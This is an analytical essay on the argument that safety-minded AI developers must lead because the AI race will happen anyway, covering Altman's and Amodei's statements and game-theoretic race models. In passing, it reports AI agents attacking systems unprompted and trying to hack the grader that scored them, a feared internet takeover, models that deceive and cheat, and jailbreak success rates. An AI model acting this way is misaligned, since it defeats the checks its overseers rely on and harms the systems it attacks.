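# The argument that responsible actors must lead because the AI race is happening anyway

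## The argument and its premises

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) who think it could end in catastrophe argue that somebody will build it whether or not they take part. They conclude that careful people should take part and should lead.

The argument concerns a few companies, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. All three work at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, and they aim to build systems well beyond today's products. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly all of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes it as "perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,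 prefers the term "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could be as little as one or two years away.

Better models come from more data, better algorithms and more compute, the computing power (mainly advanced chips) used to train and run AI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) emphasizes compute most. Several of the company's founders had earlier worked out "scaling laws", which show that models improve predictably as developers enlarge them and train them on more data. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, came mostly from a roughly 250-fold increase in compute. Amodei calls the formula "incredibly simple", and he doubts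 that abstaining would achieve much partly because others can follow it too.

Building advanced AI requires chips, which governments can withhold. The United States and its allies use export controls to limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei supports these controls because they could hold autocracies back for a few years and give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

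The fear inside the companies starts from the alignment problem, which is that nobody knows how to make sure a very capable system pursues the goals its makers intended. Anthropic compared the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice is unlikely to spot a grandmaster's. By 2026, there had been incidents that supported this fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described one involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack into the grader that scored their work. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also worried that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and that this could happen too fast for anyone to understand the result.

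Competition makes AI development more dangerous because a company in a hurry has reason to skimp on precautions. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI worries that the last stretch before AGI could become "a competitive race" that leaves too little time for safety.

A safety insider here means someone who works at or leads a frontier AI company and publicly treats catastrophic AI risk as serious. Amodei is one, and by this definition so is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They agree that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it.

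Halt advocates want an enforced worldwide agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. The most prominent are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025). Their outlook is close to what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "extinction doctrine", which holds that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence and that extinction or permanent disempowerment will probably follow. Insiders and halt advocates therefore share much of the diagnosis but disagree about what a worried person should do.

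### The standard form

Written out premise by premise, the argument runs as follows.

1. If responsible actors stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as soon (the continuation premise).
2. The outcome is better if a responsible actor is ahead than if a less responsible one is (the difference premise).
3. A responsible actor's participation does little to speed up, spread or harden the race (the low-cost premise).
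4. No agreement or enforcement could stop the race in time (the no-halt premise).
5. Therefore responsible actors ought to lead.

Short versions of the argument tend to combine some of these premises. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, calls the company's position a "calculated bet": "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. "Regardless" could mean "whatever Anthropic does", which is the continuation premise, or "whatever anybody does", which is the much stronger no-halt premise.

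The continuation premise is a reason to think that a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops but its rivals do not, would be futile. The reasoning, as analysts at Fudan University put it in discussing an Anthropic report, is that a laboratory that halts alone falls behind and still fails to achieve its wider safety aims. The Anthropic report leaves room for frontier laboratories in several countries to pause together, subject to verification. A person can therefore accept the first premise entirely and reject the fourth, as many advocates of a halt do.

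The continuation premise is false if the developers who carried on would reach the same point much later, either because they were already far behind or because they had been relying on the ones who stopped. It therefore matters how long a delay still counts as "nearly as soon". Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used the time on alignment. By that standard a delay of eighteen months would be significant, though it would be less useful if only careless developers were left to use it.

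The difference premise is false if a leader's good intentions change nothing, either because competition forces it to behave like its rivals or because nobody can control superintelligence at all. Even the insiders who rely on the premise most have been fairly explicit that it would fail in the second case. In 2023, Anthropic described a "pessimistic" scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable, and said that its job would then be to sound the alarm and help prevent anyone from developing dangerous systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

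The low-cost premise fails if a careful company's entry brings powerful AI forward, draws in more competitors, or persuades a rival government that it is in a contest. Amodei grants part of this when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The dispute is over how much, and some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why the amount matters. Say the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless developer leads and 10 per cent if a careful one does, and that a careful company's entry raises the chance of a careful leader by 30 percentage points. Entry then removes 3 points of risk (0.3 × 10). If the added competition also leaves everyone with less time, and the haste adds 4 points, the company has made the world more dangerous, even though a careful leader really is safer. In general, entry helps only when

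*q* × (*c* − *r*) > *h*,

where *q* is the gain in the chance of a careful leader, *c* and *r* are the risks under a careless and a careful leader, and *h* is the risk that entry adds through haste. The difference premise concerns only the bracket. Nobody can read *q* or *h* off it, and nobody has measured either of them well.

The no-halt premise is false only if the main powers could agree to stop, verify each other's compliance, and punish cheating before it was too late. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he saw no meaningful enforcement mechanism. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) favours international cooperation but concedes that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. Yet *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause if it were verifiable, global, and included China. His case for staying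 in the race therefore depends heavily on the belief that such a pause is unattainable.

### Companies and countries

The argument comes in two versions, and people switch between them. In the company version, a less careful company leads if a careful one stops. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early academic survey of large AI models, already treats this as the stock reply to anyone who declines to build something: "if we don't build this, someone else will", and will probably do it worse. In the national version, China leads if the democracies stop. Amodei gives both versions in consecutive sentences of *The Adolescence of Technology*. If one company holds back, others will build powerful AI "nearly as fast"; if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

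Suppose that three American companies are within two months of one another and that the best Chinese developer is four years behind. If one American company stops, the other two reach the same point about two months later, so the continuation premise is true of companies. If all three stop, it could take up to four years for anyone to reach that point, so the premise is false of countries. In this hypothetical case, competition from the other two companies would be a good reason for an employee to stay at one of the three, but competition from China would not.

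"Responsible" also means different things in the two versions. In the company version it means careful about safety, while in the national version it usually means democratic. A reckless American company in first place would therefore satisfy the national version but defeat the purpose of the company version. The no-halt premise also differs. A government can bind every company under its jurisdiction, and Amodei himself thinks regulation and industry standards could manage the race among companies within democracies. But no Western legislature can bind the Chinese government, so the national version has to rest on a judgement about diplomacy and enforcement between rival countries.

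The national version usually adds the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for a national race: that AGI is feasible soon, that a country gains such an advantage by controlling AGI when its rivals do not, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets AGI, and that some other power is racing or is likely to. They then model the situation as a game between two countries. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

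Each country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, 2 rather than 0 if it races), but both would do better if neither raced than if both did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The no-halt premise amounts to the claim that nobody can get both countries to the better outcome and keep them there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the game in order to criticize it, and they dispute several of the scores.

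Their game measures national self-interest. The safety insiders' argument is moral, so it also requires that a democratic victory be much better for the world, not just for the winner. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates that claim from several others that advocates of racing tend to bundle with it, and points out an ambiguity in how they treat China's reaction. An advocate could hold that an American push is worthwhile even if it provokes a Chinese one, but Mateusz observes that advocates more often hold that China would race anyway. The second position is more comfortable because a rival who is certain to race cannot be provoked into it. Anyone who takes it is using the continuation premise to avoid arguing for the low-cost premise. Both premises treat the race as exogenous, meaning that its existence and speed do not depend on what the actor in question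 does.

### Permission and duty

The argument can also have either of two conclusions. The weak conclusion is that taking part is permissible, so a worried researcher may work at a frontier company without doing wrong. The strong conclusion, listed above, is that responsible actors have a duty to lead.

Even the weak conclusion assumes that comparing outcomes settles what a person may morally do, which none of the four premises establishes. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raises this objection by citing the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that integrity matters too. On his view, it makes a moral difference whether I or somebody else builds the harmful thing, even if it will exist either way. Someone who agrees with him could accept all four premises and still refuse the job. An insider can answer that refusing also harms people if it really does hand the lead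 to someone careless.

A duty to lead also requires that leading do more good than the other things the same people could do with the same money and talent, such as working for a regulator or campaigning for a treaty. And it requires that being first matter, rather than just being close. The reasons insiders give don't fully support this last premise. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need access to frontier models because many dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and warned against leaving the most safety-conscious researchers with systems "far behind the frontier". That is a reason to keep up, but not necessarily to lead. Amodei's other main reason is the "race to the top", Anthropic's name for competition that pushes companies to match each other's safety practices. He thinks this works better for the leading company, but adds in a footnote that it works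 to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

The two conclusions differ on how to judge an engineer who resigns from a frontier company over its risks. Under the weak one, resigning is a choice that others need not make, but under the strong one, it may be wrong if the duty falls on individuals as well as companies.

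## How AI company insiders have made the argument

### When the feared rival was Google

Sam Altman made the argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and that December he, Musk and others founded OpenAI. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

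Altman's note to Musk gives the company version of the argument, but it skips a step. He asserts the no-halt premise about humanity as a whole, but the continuation premise, which he also needs, doesn't follow from it. AI could be certain to arrive eventually and still arrive ten years later if the ablest people stayed out. He also told Musk that the project could probably recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers. If so, its entry would very likely have changed the speed of the field, unless those researchers would have worked just as fast for Google. He gives no evidence for any of this and no reason to think Google would be worse, though it may be unfair to expect more from a private note to someone who shared his worry.

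OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, argued that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI capability because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough. It also promised that OpenAI would stop competing and help if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first. This promise follows naturally from the difference premise, under which racing is worthwhile only against a careless rival.

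Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), the company presents continued AI progress as a forecast. It says it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but it has to plan for what it expects. It cites roughly tenfold annual growth in the compute used to train the largest models, and their success at overcoming supposed obstacles such as logical reasoning. Training a model also still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend much more. Because these trends include the work of the people who trained GPT-3, some of whom now ran Anthropic, they can't show where AI would have headed without those people.

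Anthropic did not take the low-cost premise for granted. It worried that research meant to improve safety could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, and called this a "difficult trade-off". It generally did not publish its capabilities research. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but began releasing it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also did not assert the no-halt premise. It wrote that if safety turned out to be close to unsolvable, people might have to concentrate on safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime".

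The "calculated bet" passage in *Claude's Constitution* is a much shorter statement of the company version. Its argument applies only if powerful AI is coming regardless, and Askell and colleagues offer no evidence there that it is. They also concede that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic's defence is therefore that it is doing the best it can in a situation that better coordination would have avoided. The strength of that defence depends largely on whether the situation can still change.

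### China takes Google's place

By July 2024, Altman was making the argument about countries. In a *Washington Post* article, he presented AI led by the United States and its allies and AI controlled by authoritarian governments as the only two possibilities.

Amodei offered more specific evidence for the national version of the argument. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models, he told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that three to five American companies, and now one Chinese company, could build models at or near the frontier. He thought this made export controls even more important. By his count, though, other American companies were still a much better reason than China to think a pause by one company would be futile.

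Amodei makes the argument more fully in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Near the end, he calls the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and that rivals at home and abroad would carry on if others stopped. In his view, people were probably bound to discover how to build it once they had the transistor, or arguably once they had fire. He also sees no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, because AI is worth so much to them.

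So he asserts the continuation premise in both versions, and the no-halt premise as well, but the support for them is uneven. The remark about fire concerns whether AI would ever exist. Several hundred thousand years separate fire from the transistor, so the remark can't help anyone estimate how much time a pause in 2026 would gain.

The simplicity of the recipe is more relevant, but Amodei himself goes on to argue that a recipe is not much use without ingredients. He thinks export controls can slow the autocracies "for a few years". If the controls work, the autocracies may keep going but will not arrive "nearly as soon", so on his own account the continuation premise holds for companies but not for countries.

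Amodei's policy depends on that delay, which democracies could "spend" on safety while still moving fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". He describes the result as a "slight moderation" in AI development. He admits that taking time to make AI safe is in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead.

Amodei's weakest support is for his claim about what authoritarian countries would do. In this passage he infers it from the value of the technology and cites nothing that Chinese leaders have said or done. His political evidence is about the United States, where he writes that policymakers had largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation because AI promises trillions of dollars a year. That is good evidence that restraint is politically difficult in the United States, but it has little bearing on what China would do. Early in the essay he also warns that believing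 in inevitable doom is "self-fulfilling", but he does not consider whether believing that nobody can slow down could be self-fulfilling too.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls and disrupted Chinese distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic wanted the democracies to lead, and thought these steps might put them 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the United States has not acted, and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is competitive near the frontier or even ahead.

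The paper makes the national version of the argument throughout, and much of it defends the premise that it matters who leads. Anthropic expects the political system that produces the most advanced AI to shape the rules for using it. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. The company also imagines that China had been first to build a model like its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws by itself. In that scenario, the CCP could have used the model against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

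Anthropic adds some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025. When a US government centre tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This suggests that the DeepSeek model is much easier for a bad actor to misuse, but it isn't evidence that American companies could keep control of a superintelligence and Chinese ones couldn't. A safety insider whose main fear is loss of control needs evidence of that too.

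Anthropic also argues that a lead should help with safety, because when two countries are nearly tied, their companies feel pressure to release models without proper precautions and their governments hesitate to regulate. It believes that talks with China about safety would also go best if the United States were well ahead. This reasoning is plausible, but American companies would still be under pressure from one another, however far behind China was.

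Anthropic objects to calling the competition over AI a "race" because the word suggests a finish line and a permanent winner. It expects a continuing contest for advantage, in which adoption and worldwide sales matter as well as the quality of models. Yet in the same paper it describes the contest for AI leadership as largely "a race for compute" and wants to avert a "neck-and-neck race" in 2028. If Anthropic is right that there is no finish line, being first at any particular moment is less decisive, and it is harder to say when a country could safely use up its lead.

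One of Anthropic's claims is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that authoritarian countries would simply keep going. The company says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier partly through talent, but also by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese laboratories would soon have nothing better to distil. They could continue, but presumably more slowly. If so, the speed of the race depends partly on what American companies do.

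### From "untenable" to "we must slow"

Over the summer of 2026, more insiders began to talk about the speed of AI development. On 4 June, Anthropic published a report on AI that builds its own successors. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, described the report as arguably more important than the company's disputes with the US government that month. In July, over 1,200 employees of AI laboratories signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Early in September, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, posted viral warnings about dangerous acceleration. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed four days later, according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State* (Shultz, 2026).

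Amodei's new essay reversed his most quotable claim from January, arguing that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Puel (2026) introduced a French translation of the essay in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, compared the two positions, and called the change a turnaround. Altman and Musk, who had written to each other in 2015, both endorsed the new essay.

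Amodei had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the building of AI and because the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. He said he had not supported earlier calls for a pause because he thought developers in 2023 would have had no good use for the time. The models were too weak for developers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them.

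That is a good reason to value extra time more highly, but it doesn't answer his January argument. He had called slowing untenable, not pointless, because rivals had too much to gain and nobody could enforce a deal. Neither the acceleration nor the incident makes a deal easier to enforce, although fear might make governments more willing to try.

The new plan avoids much of this problem by requiring little of China at first. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic committed itself to that step alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and companies would continue training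 models throughout.

Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed any further (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes his belief that such measures could widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years" (*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). He told CBS News that his position on China was "hawkish".

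The plan is thus closer to January's than it first appears. Both would hold China back and use the gap for safety, but the later one would use much more of it. The sums are tight. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, which happens to match the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May. But in May the company put the existing lead at only "at least several months". If the democracies also insist on finishing ahead, they cannot spend all of it. With a lead of *L* months and a safety margin of *m*, they can slow down by at most

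*L* − *m*

months. A lead of 18 months and a margin of 6 would allow a year's delay, whereas a lead of 7 months and the same margin would allow one month. And the more of their lead they spend, the closer they come to the neck-and-neck competition that Anthropic itself considers dangerous.

The argument then depends on how bad it would be to fall behind. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He says projects associated with the CCP would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better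 model would lead to military domination when drones also require factories, minerals and trained crews. He also accuses Amodei of assuming, whenever the subject is China, that AI will obey governments. That charge isn't quite fair, since Amodei considers both the case in which China loses control of its AI and the case in which it doesn't.

The phrase "carefully preventing" is harder to defend. In the same essay, Amodei writes that incidents like the one at OpenAI, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. By his own evidence, American companies were not yet preventing the problem, though they may well be more careful than Chinese ones.

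### A pause that includes China

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. He still thought that slowing down was necessary and that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons it was undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

Amodei also said he does not see the race to the top as "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Good practices spread partly because they attract recruits, and he believes Anthropic has in this way made AI less risky than if the company had never existed. He treats being in front as useful but not essential among companies, whereas among countries he treats it as something democracies cannot give up.

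The essay answers the objection that China would take advantage of a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes the reply: the United States has other ways of restraining China, it must weigh that worry against the need for safety, and it is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, does not think the lead is nearly long enough. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international agreement. Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take, since the national lead might just cover a year or two, but no plausible lead would cover ten.

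On 6 December, six days after the essay, Amodei went further in a post on X, which International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it". He rated the chances of such a pause "very low", especially the chances of keeping it in place for long, but added that "we should try". He thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

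This is hard to reconcile fully with "undesirable". Fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first is no reason to refuse a verifiable pause that binds them too. But such a pause would still delay AI's benefits, and there is less need to wait if people can build AI safely. Either Amodei decided that an extra year or two was worth the delay in benefits, or he had only ever meant pauses that leave China out. In both cases, he now opposes a global pause only because he thinks it isn't feasible.

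Amodei thinks a "global slowdown" is more realistic. Democracies would slow their own development through strong regulation, while export controls, action against distillation and better security at the laboratories held China back. The two sides would also negotiate some restraint, such as hotlines for incidents and bans on the most horrific military uses. China would also slow itself down "a bit", because AI is a political threat to the CCP, much as its technology industry was. This is a substantial change from January, when he said authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He now thinks Beijing has a motive for restraint that doesn't depend on American pressure or a treaty. His only evidence is the comparison with the party's treatment of its technology companies, which is not strong, but he had no better evidence for the January claim.

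Over the year, Amodei dropped his claim that slowing down substantially is untenable. He had also said he could not see a halt happening, but came to consider one unlikely but worth attempting. He still held that the United States should not pause alone and that authoritarian states must not be first. Altman's endorsement in September suggests that he, as head of OpenAI, had moved in the same direction, at least on slowing down.

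### The same reasoning inside DeepSeek

An engineer at DeepSeek made a very similar case the day after Amodei's September essay appeared. Liu Shengyu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match his work within six months to a year. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he says that if he slacked off or even sabotaged a model's training, "other companies' models would develop all the same" and end his career anyway. He feels he has no choice but to join the "cruel arms race".

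Liu mainly fears losing his craft and seeing a few companies control the most powerful AI, so he is not a safety insider. But he relies on the continuation premise just as Altman and Amodei do, and he has his own version of the difference premise. He wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone. He does not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide that, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. He fears that Anthropic will lead, while Amodei fears that China will, and each can cite the other's work as proof that the race will go on without him.

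## What it means for a race to be happening anyway

Liu and Amodei both treat the race as something that would go on without them. This is much closer to the truth for Liu, who is one engineer among many, than for Amodei, who runs one of the leading companies.

A race is exogenous to an actor only if the actor's rivals would put in the same effort whatever it did. If their effort responds to the actor's, the race is at least partly endogenous.

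A race is exogenous to an actor if rivals would build powerful AI on the same date whether the actor carried on or stopped. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the evidence has to be indirect. Relevant evidence includes whether rivals train on the actor's models or copy its methods, whether they raise money by pointing to its success, and whether they had committed themselves before it entered. Stopping would delay rivals who relied on the actor's work, but it might speed up rivals who picked up its staff and customers.

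The continuation premise requires rivals to be close behind the leader as well as unaffected by its decisions. If the leader's only rival were years behind, the leader would still delay powerful AI by stopping, even if the rival did not react.

### Claims that sound the same

People often defend the claim that the race is exogenous by arguing for a different claim, such as that powerful AI is bound to arrive eventually. Amodei's remark about fire and the transistor supports only this second claim. Even if powerful AI were certain to exist by 2060, a government's decisions might move its arrival by decades, and the race would then depend largely on what that government did.

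Another substitute is the claim that any one company is replaceable. If a company closed, its researchers, investors and customers would go elsewhere, and the remaining companies might soon be doing as much work as all of them had done before. Closing would then be futile, but only because its rivals had expanded in response. The claim also holds for only one company at a time, because if they all closed, nobody would be left to hire the staff.

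Pointing out that rivals exist is the weakest substitute for showing that they would race whatever the leader did, because a rival may be racing in response to the leader. Mateusz gives the example of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, which he attributes to the Manhattan Project and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An American official in 1950 could have truthfully said that the Soviet Union was building bombs but, on Mateusz's account, would have been wrong to add that it would have done so whatever America did.

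### An employee, a company and a country

For most employees of a frontier company, the race is exogenous for practical purposes. The company can hire someone else, and its competitors will not notice. The exceptions are a few researchers whose ideas the whole field copies, and perhaps people whose resignation would make news. (Whether being replaceable excuses anyone is a moral question, which comes later.)

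A leading company is in a different position. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three companies compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Spending more speeds up its progress and improves its odds of winning the prize, but also adds danger. The company counts only a third of that danger because it ignores the harm to the other two. Racing this way, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest.

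Gan borrows the 18 months from a forecasting scenario as an assumption and fits the model to it, so neither number is an estimate for real companies. The more useful result concerns what happens when only one company holds back. If it holds back a lot, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. If it holds back a little, their response depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company stands to keep without it, and speed up if it is worth less. When the prize is nearly everything, a rival whose odds have just improved has more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain by hurrying.

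Leaving the race altogether could have a bigger effect than holding back. With two companies in the race instead of three, Gan's takeoff period is about 28 months. But this assumes that the number of companies doesn't change the total danger at a given pace. If each company adds a fixed amount of danger, the link between the number of companies and their speed is weaker, and beyond three companies it can reverse. So a company's own choices partly shape the race it faces, but working out by how much, and sometimes even in which direction, takes evidence from the companies' history as well as theory.

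The race depends largely on what the United States itself does, partly because so many of the competitors are American companies, and the US government can impose rules on all of them at once.

That leaves China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that refrains from racing makes its opponent substantially less likely to race. Racing can convince the opponent that it must race too or be dominated, and may wrongly persuade it that mutual restraint is impossible. A country that isn't racing can also influence its opponent in other ways, such as deterrence and cooperation. They take no position on whether to race against an opponent who is certain to race "no matter what happens", because they don't believe such an opponent exists. Whether China is such an opponent is a question of evidence, but the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that it is certain to race.

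### When racing is the best response

A side's best response is the choice that gives it the best outcome given what the other side does. A pair of choices is an equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) if each is a best response to the other, so that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as the "classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. Both are also true of the assurance game, often called the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would still want to race if it knew that all the others had slowed down, while in an assurance game it would want to slow down too.

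*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, presents a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less weight to safety. The first to reach AGI gets a larger payoff than the second, and a country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

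To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75 per cent chance of coming first. If the shared cost is 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with country A's first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma (cost 1) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

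A does better by racing whether B holds back (7 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 3). The same is true of B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, even though each would get 6 rather than 5 if both held back. In the next case, the shared cost rises to 3 and everything else stays the same.

| Assurance game (cost 3) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
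| **A races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B races, A should still race, because 3 beats 1. But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, because 6 beats 5. So both racing and neither racing are equilibria. A's better response to B holding back switches at a cost of 2, which is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone (an extra 25 per cent chance of a prize worth 8 more).

In the first table, a sensible rival races whatever A does, so A is right to take the race as given. In the second, "they will race anyway" is a prediction, and A's choice depends on how confident A is in it. If *b* is the chance that B races, holding back is worth 6 − 5*b* to A and racing is worth 5 − 2*b*, so A should race if it thinks *b* is above one third. B can reason in the same way about A. If each country thinks the other is more than one third likely to race, both will race, and each will take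 the other's racing as proof that it was right.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple formula for how dangerous AI has to be for the second table to apply. It considers a race to superintelligence in which the alternative is that nobody builds it. If doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 10 per cent at *k* = 9 and 1 per cent at *k* = 99. Several heads of AI companies have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates the race may well not be a prisoner's dilemma.

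The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose, which is what advocates of a national race talk about most. The post is right that fear of losing can't turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing would be, the less suspicion of a rival it takes to justify racing. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the chance of doom is 20 per cent. If losing to a rival who controls its AI is worth −1, racing is the best response once the rival is more than about 56 per cent likely to race. If losing is as bad as doom, that threshold falls to 20 per cent. An agreement is possible in both cases, but in the second each side needs far more assurance that the other will keep it.

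Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising their own prisoner's dilemma. They lower the score for racing together from 2 to 1, because of the added risks, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a winner may not gain complete dominance. Racing alone then scores the same as holding back together. But racing is still better if the opponent races, so a player with any doubt that the opponent will hold back has reason to race. They therefore rely on the further benefits of cooperation to make restraint the better choice.

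Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly whether to race until one of them reaches AGI. Each country can hold back as long as the other does, and race permanently after a breach. This can keep both at the slower pace even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that each can detect a breach, AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and mutual restraint leaves both better off in the meantime than mutual racing. The threat of retaliation weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that breaks the deal may win before the other can punish it. A race can therefore be endogenous for years and become nearly exogenous towards the end.

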